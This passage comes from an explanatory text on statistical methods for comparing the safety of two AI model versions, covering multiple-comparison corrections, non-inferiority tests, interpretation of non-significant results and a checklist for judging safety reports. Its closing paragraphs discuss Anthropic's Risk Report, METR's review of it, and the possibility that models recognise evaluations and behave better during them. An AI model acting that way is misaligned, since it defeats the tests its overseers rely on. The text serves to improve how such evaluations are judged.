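or about 75 percent. Each category in the running example would need about 1,990 prompts per version instead of 1,140. Without the extra prompts, power in each category drops to 47 percent.

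Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 12, the next with 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared, which suits a search for categories worth a second study. Chandrahas offers both methods and insists on counting every comparison the evaluator performed, including those left out of the report. In his reanalysis of nine models, he therefore corrected for all 36 pairs, although he was interested in only eight of them.

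No correction for multiple comparisons is needed if the plan names one primary outcome, such as the failure rate over all categories together, and reports the rest only descriptively. This keeps full power for the main question but can hide a serious regression. Suppose A fails on 4 percent of prompts in each of twelve equally large categories, while B fails on 1.5 percent in eleven of them and 7.5 percent in the twelfth. B's overall rate is 2 percent, half of A's. With 1,140 prompts per version spread evenly, the twelfth category gets 95, and a separate test there would detect the increase only about 18 percent of the time.

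Another option is to test the categories in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full 5 percent level, and stop at the first non-significant result. The order is hard to choose because the most serious harms, which seem to belong first, usually produce the fewest failures. If they go first, the first test will probably be inconclusive and end the procedure.

Models that pool categories, such as HiBayES, pull each category's estimate towards the others. If a category has eight failures in 100 prompts, and the other categories count as much as 100 extra prompts with a 2 percent failure rate, the category's estimated failure rate is 5 percent instead of 8. This adjustment can correct for bad luck, but it can just as easily hide a real regression.

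To claim that B is no worse than A in any category, the developer needs B to pass twelve non-inferiority tests, one per category. These tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single real regression makes the claim false and the test for that category already limits the risk of missing it. But requiring B to pass every test lowers power. If the categories are independent and each test has 80 percent power, a B that is just as safe as A passes all twelve only 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 2.25 times as many prompts per category.

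A reasonable plan combines these, with one primary test for overall improvement and non-inferiority tests in the two or three categories where a regression would block the release. For the other categories, it reports intervals without a pass/fail judgment.

### Reading a result that is not significant

A study can find "no significant difference" because the two versions are about equally safe, or because it used too few prompts, say 20, to detect a difference. Developers often assume the first. The confidence interval for the difference distinguishes the two cases because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data. Comparing this interval with the non-inferiority margin leads to one of four conclusions.

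The table uses 1,140 prompts per version and a margin of 1 point. Version A fails 46 times in every row, and a positive difference means version B is worse.

| B's failures | 95 percent interval for B minus A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | −3.4 to −0.6 points | B is safer |
| 36 | −2.4 to +0.7 points | B is not worse by the margin or more |
| 43 | −1.9 to +1.3 points | Inconclusive |
| 80 | +1.1 to +4.9 points | B is worse by more than the margin |

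The results with 36 and 43 failures are both non-significant, but only one supports a release. An interval can also lie entirely above zero while its upper end stays below the margin. The report should then say that B is somewhat worse and that the difference is within the amount the plan accepted.

In the inconclusive case, B's observed failure rate is 3.8 percent, slightly below A's 4.0, and the p-value is 0.75. A press release could truthfully say that B had fewer failures and that the difference was not significant, yet B could be 1.3 points worse, which would mean 13,000 extra unsafe responses per million. Even the more lenient 90 percent interval, which matches the one-sided 5 percent test from the earlier planning, has an upper end of 1.07 points, so B fails the non-inferiority test.

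The interval does exclude an improvement of 2 points, the smallest that would have justified moving to B, so a developer who wanted B for its safety needs no further testing. If the developer wants B for its speed, it's still unclear whether any extra harm is tolerable, and the sensible next step is a new study. If the versions are equally safe, that study needs about 4,750 fresh prompts per version for 80 percent power. Adding another 1,140 prompts to the old data and testing for a difference again at the 5 percent level would be a second look, which has the 8.3 percent false-alarm rate given above.

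Some evaluators respond to a disappointing result by calculating the study's power from the difference they observed. This adds nothing to the p-value. For the usual test, with z the observed difference in standard errors and Φ the normal distribution's cumulative probability,

observed power = Φ(|z| − 1.96) + Φ(−|z| − 1.96)

and z also determines the p-value, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50 percent, and the 0.75 here gives 6 percent. Every clearly non-significant result will therefore look underpowered, however large the study. This one had 80 percent power against the 2-point difference it was planned to detect. Kaur's reporting template also has an entry called "observed power", but it refers to a difference fixed beforehand and so avoids the problem.

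### Judging someone else's comparison

Readers of a safety report have to work backwards from the published numbers. Kaur's template lists 22 fields that a developer should fill in when a test of one model finds no failures. The following questions cover most of the template, with additions for comparing two versions.

1. What was one trial (a prompt, a response or a whole campaign), and do the failures and the total use the same unit?
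2. How many failures and how many trials did each version have, as exact counts?
3. How many responses did each prompt get, and how strongly did outcomes within a prompt or template correlate?
4. Did both versions face the same prompts, settings, attack methods and judge? Without this, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, the two rates may not measure comparable things.
5. What difference could the study detect, with what power, and did the developer choose it in advance?
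6. How many categories did the developer test, and how often did anyone look at the results before the end?
7. How closely do the prompts resemble real use, and does the result hold for rewordings and for new kinds of attack?
8. How often does the procedure find the problem in a model that is known to have it?

Most reports do not answer question 2. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one harm rate in them had an exact numerator and denominator, and none of the documents reported how outcomes were correlated. Newer reports may do better, though Anthropic's September 2026 card still gives some rates without a count. Counts matter because failure rates of 4 and 2 percent give a p-value of 0.41 with 100 prompts per version and 0.0002 with 2,000.

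Question 8 is about sensitivity, and it applies even when no one can calculate power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argues that unknown severe misalignment in its models is unlikely, partly on the basis of its alignment assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The *Risk Report* itself lists as a limitation that the models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

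The METR review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Still, a power analysis leads to the same objection METR raised. Suppose a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and an assessment wrongly flags a safe model 5 percent of the time. If the assessment catches 80 percent of unsafe models, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 17 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, a clean result lowers the probability only to 42 percent.

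Kaur's remedy is a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the procedure detects it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate. Even a published rate could be too optimistic. If the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better in them, while the reference model does not, the procedure will detect the capability less often in the model under test than in the reference model.
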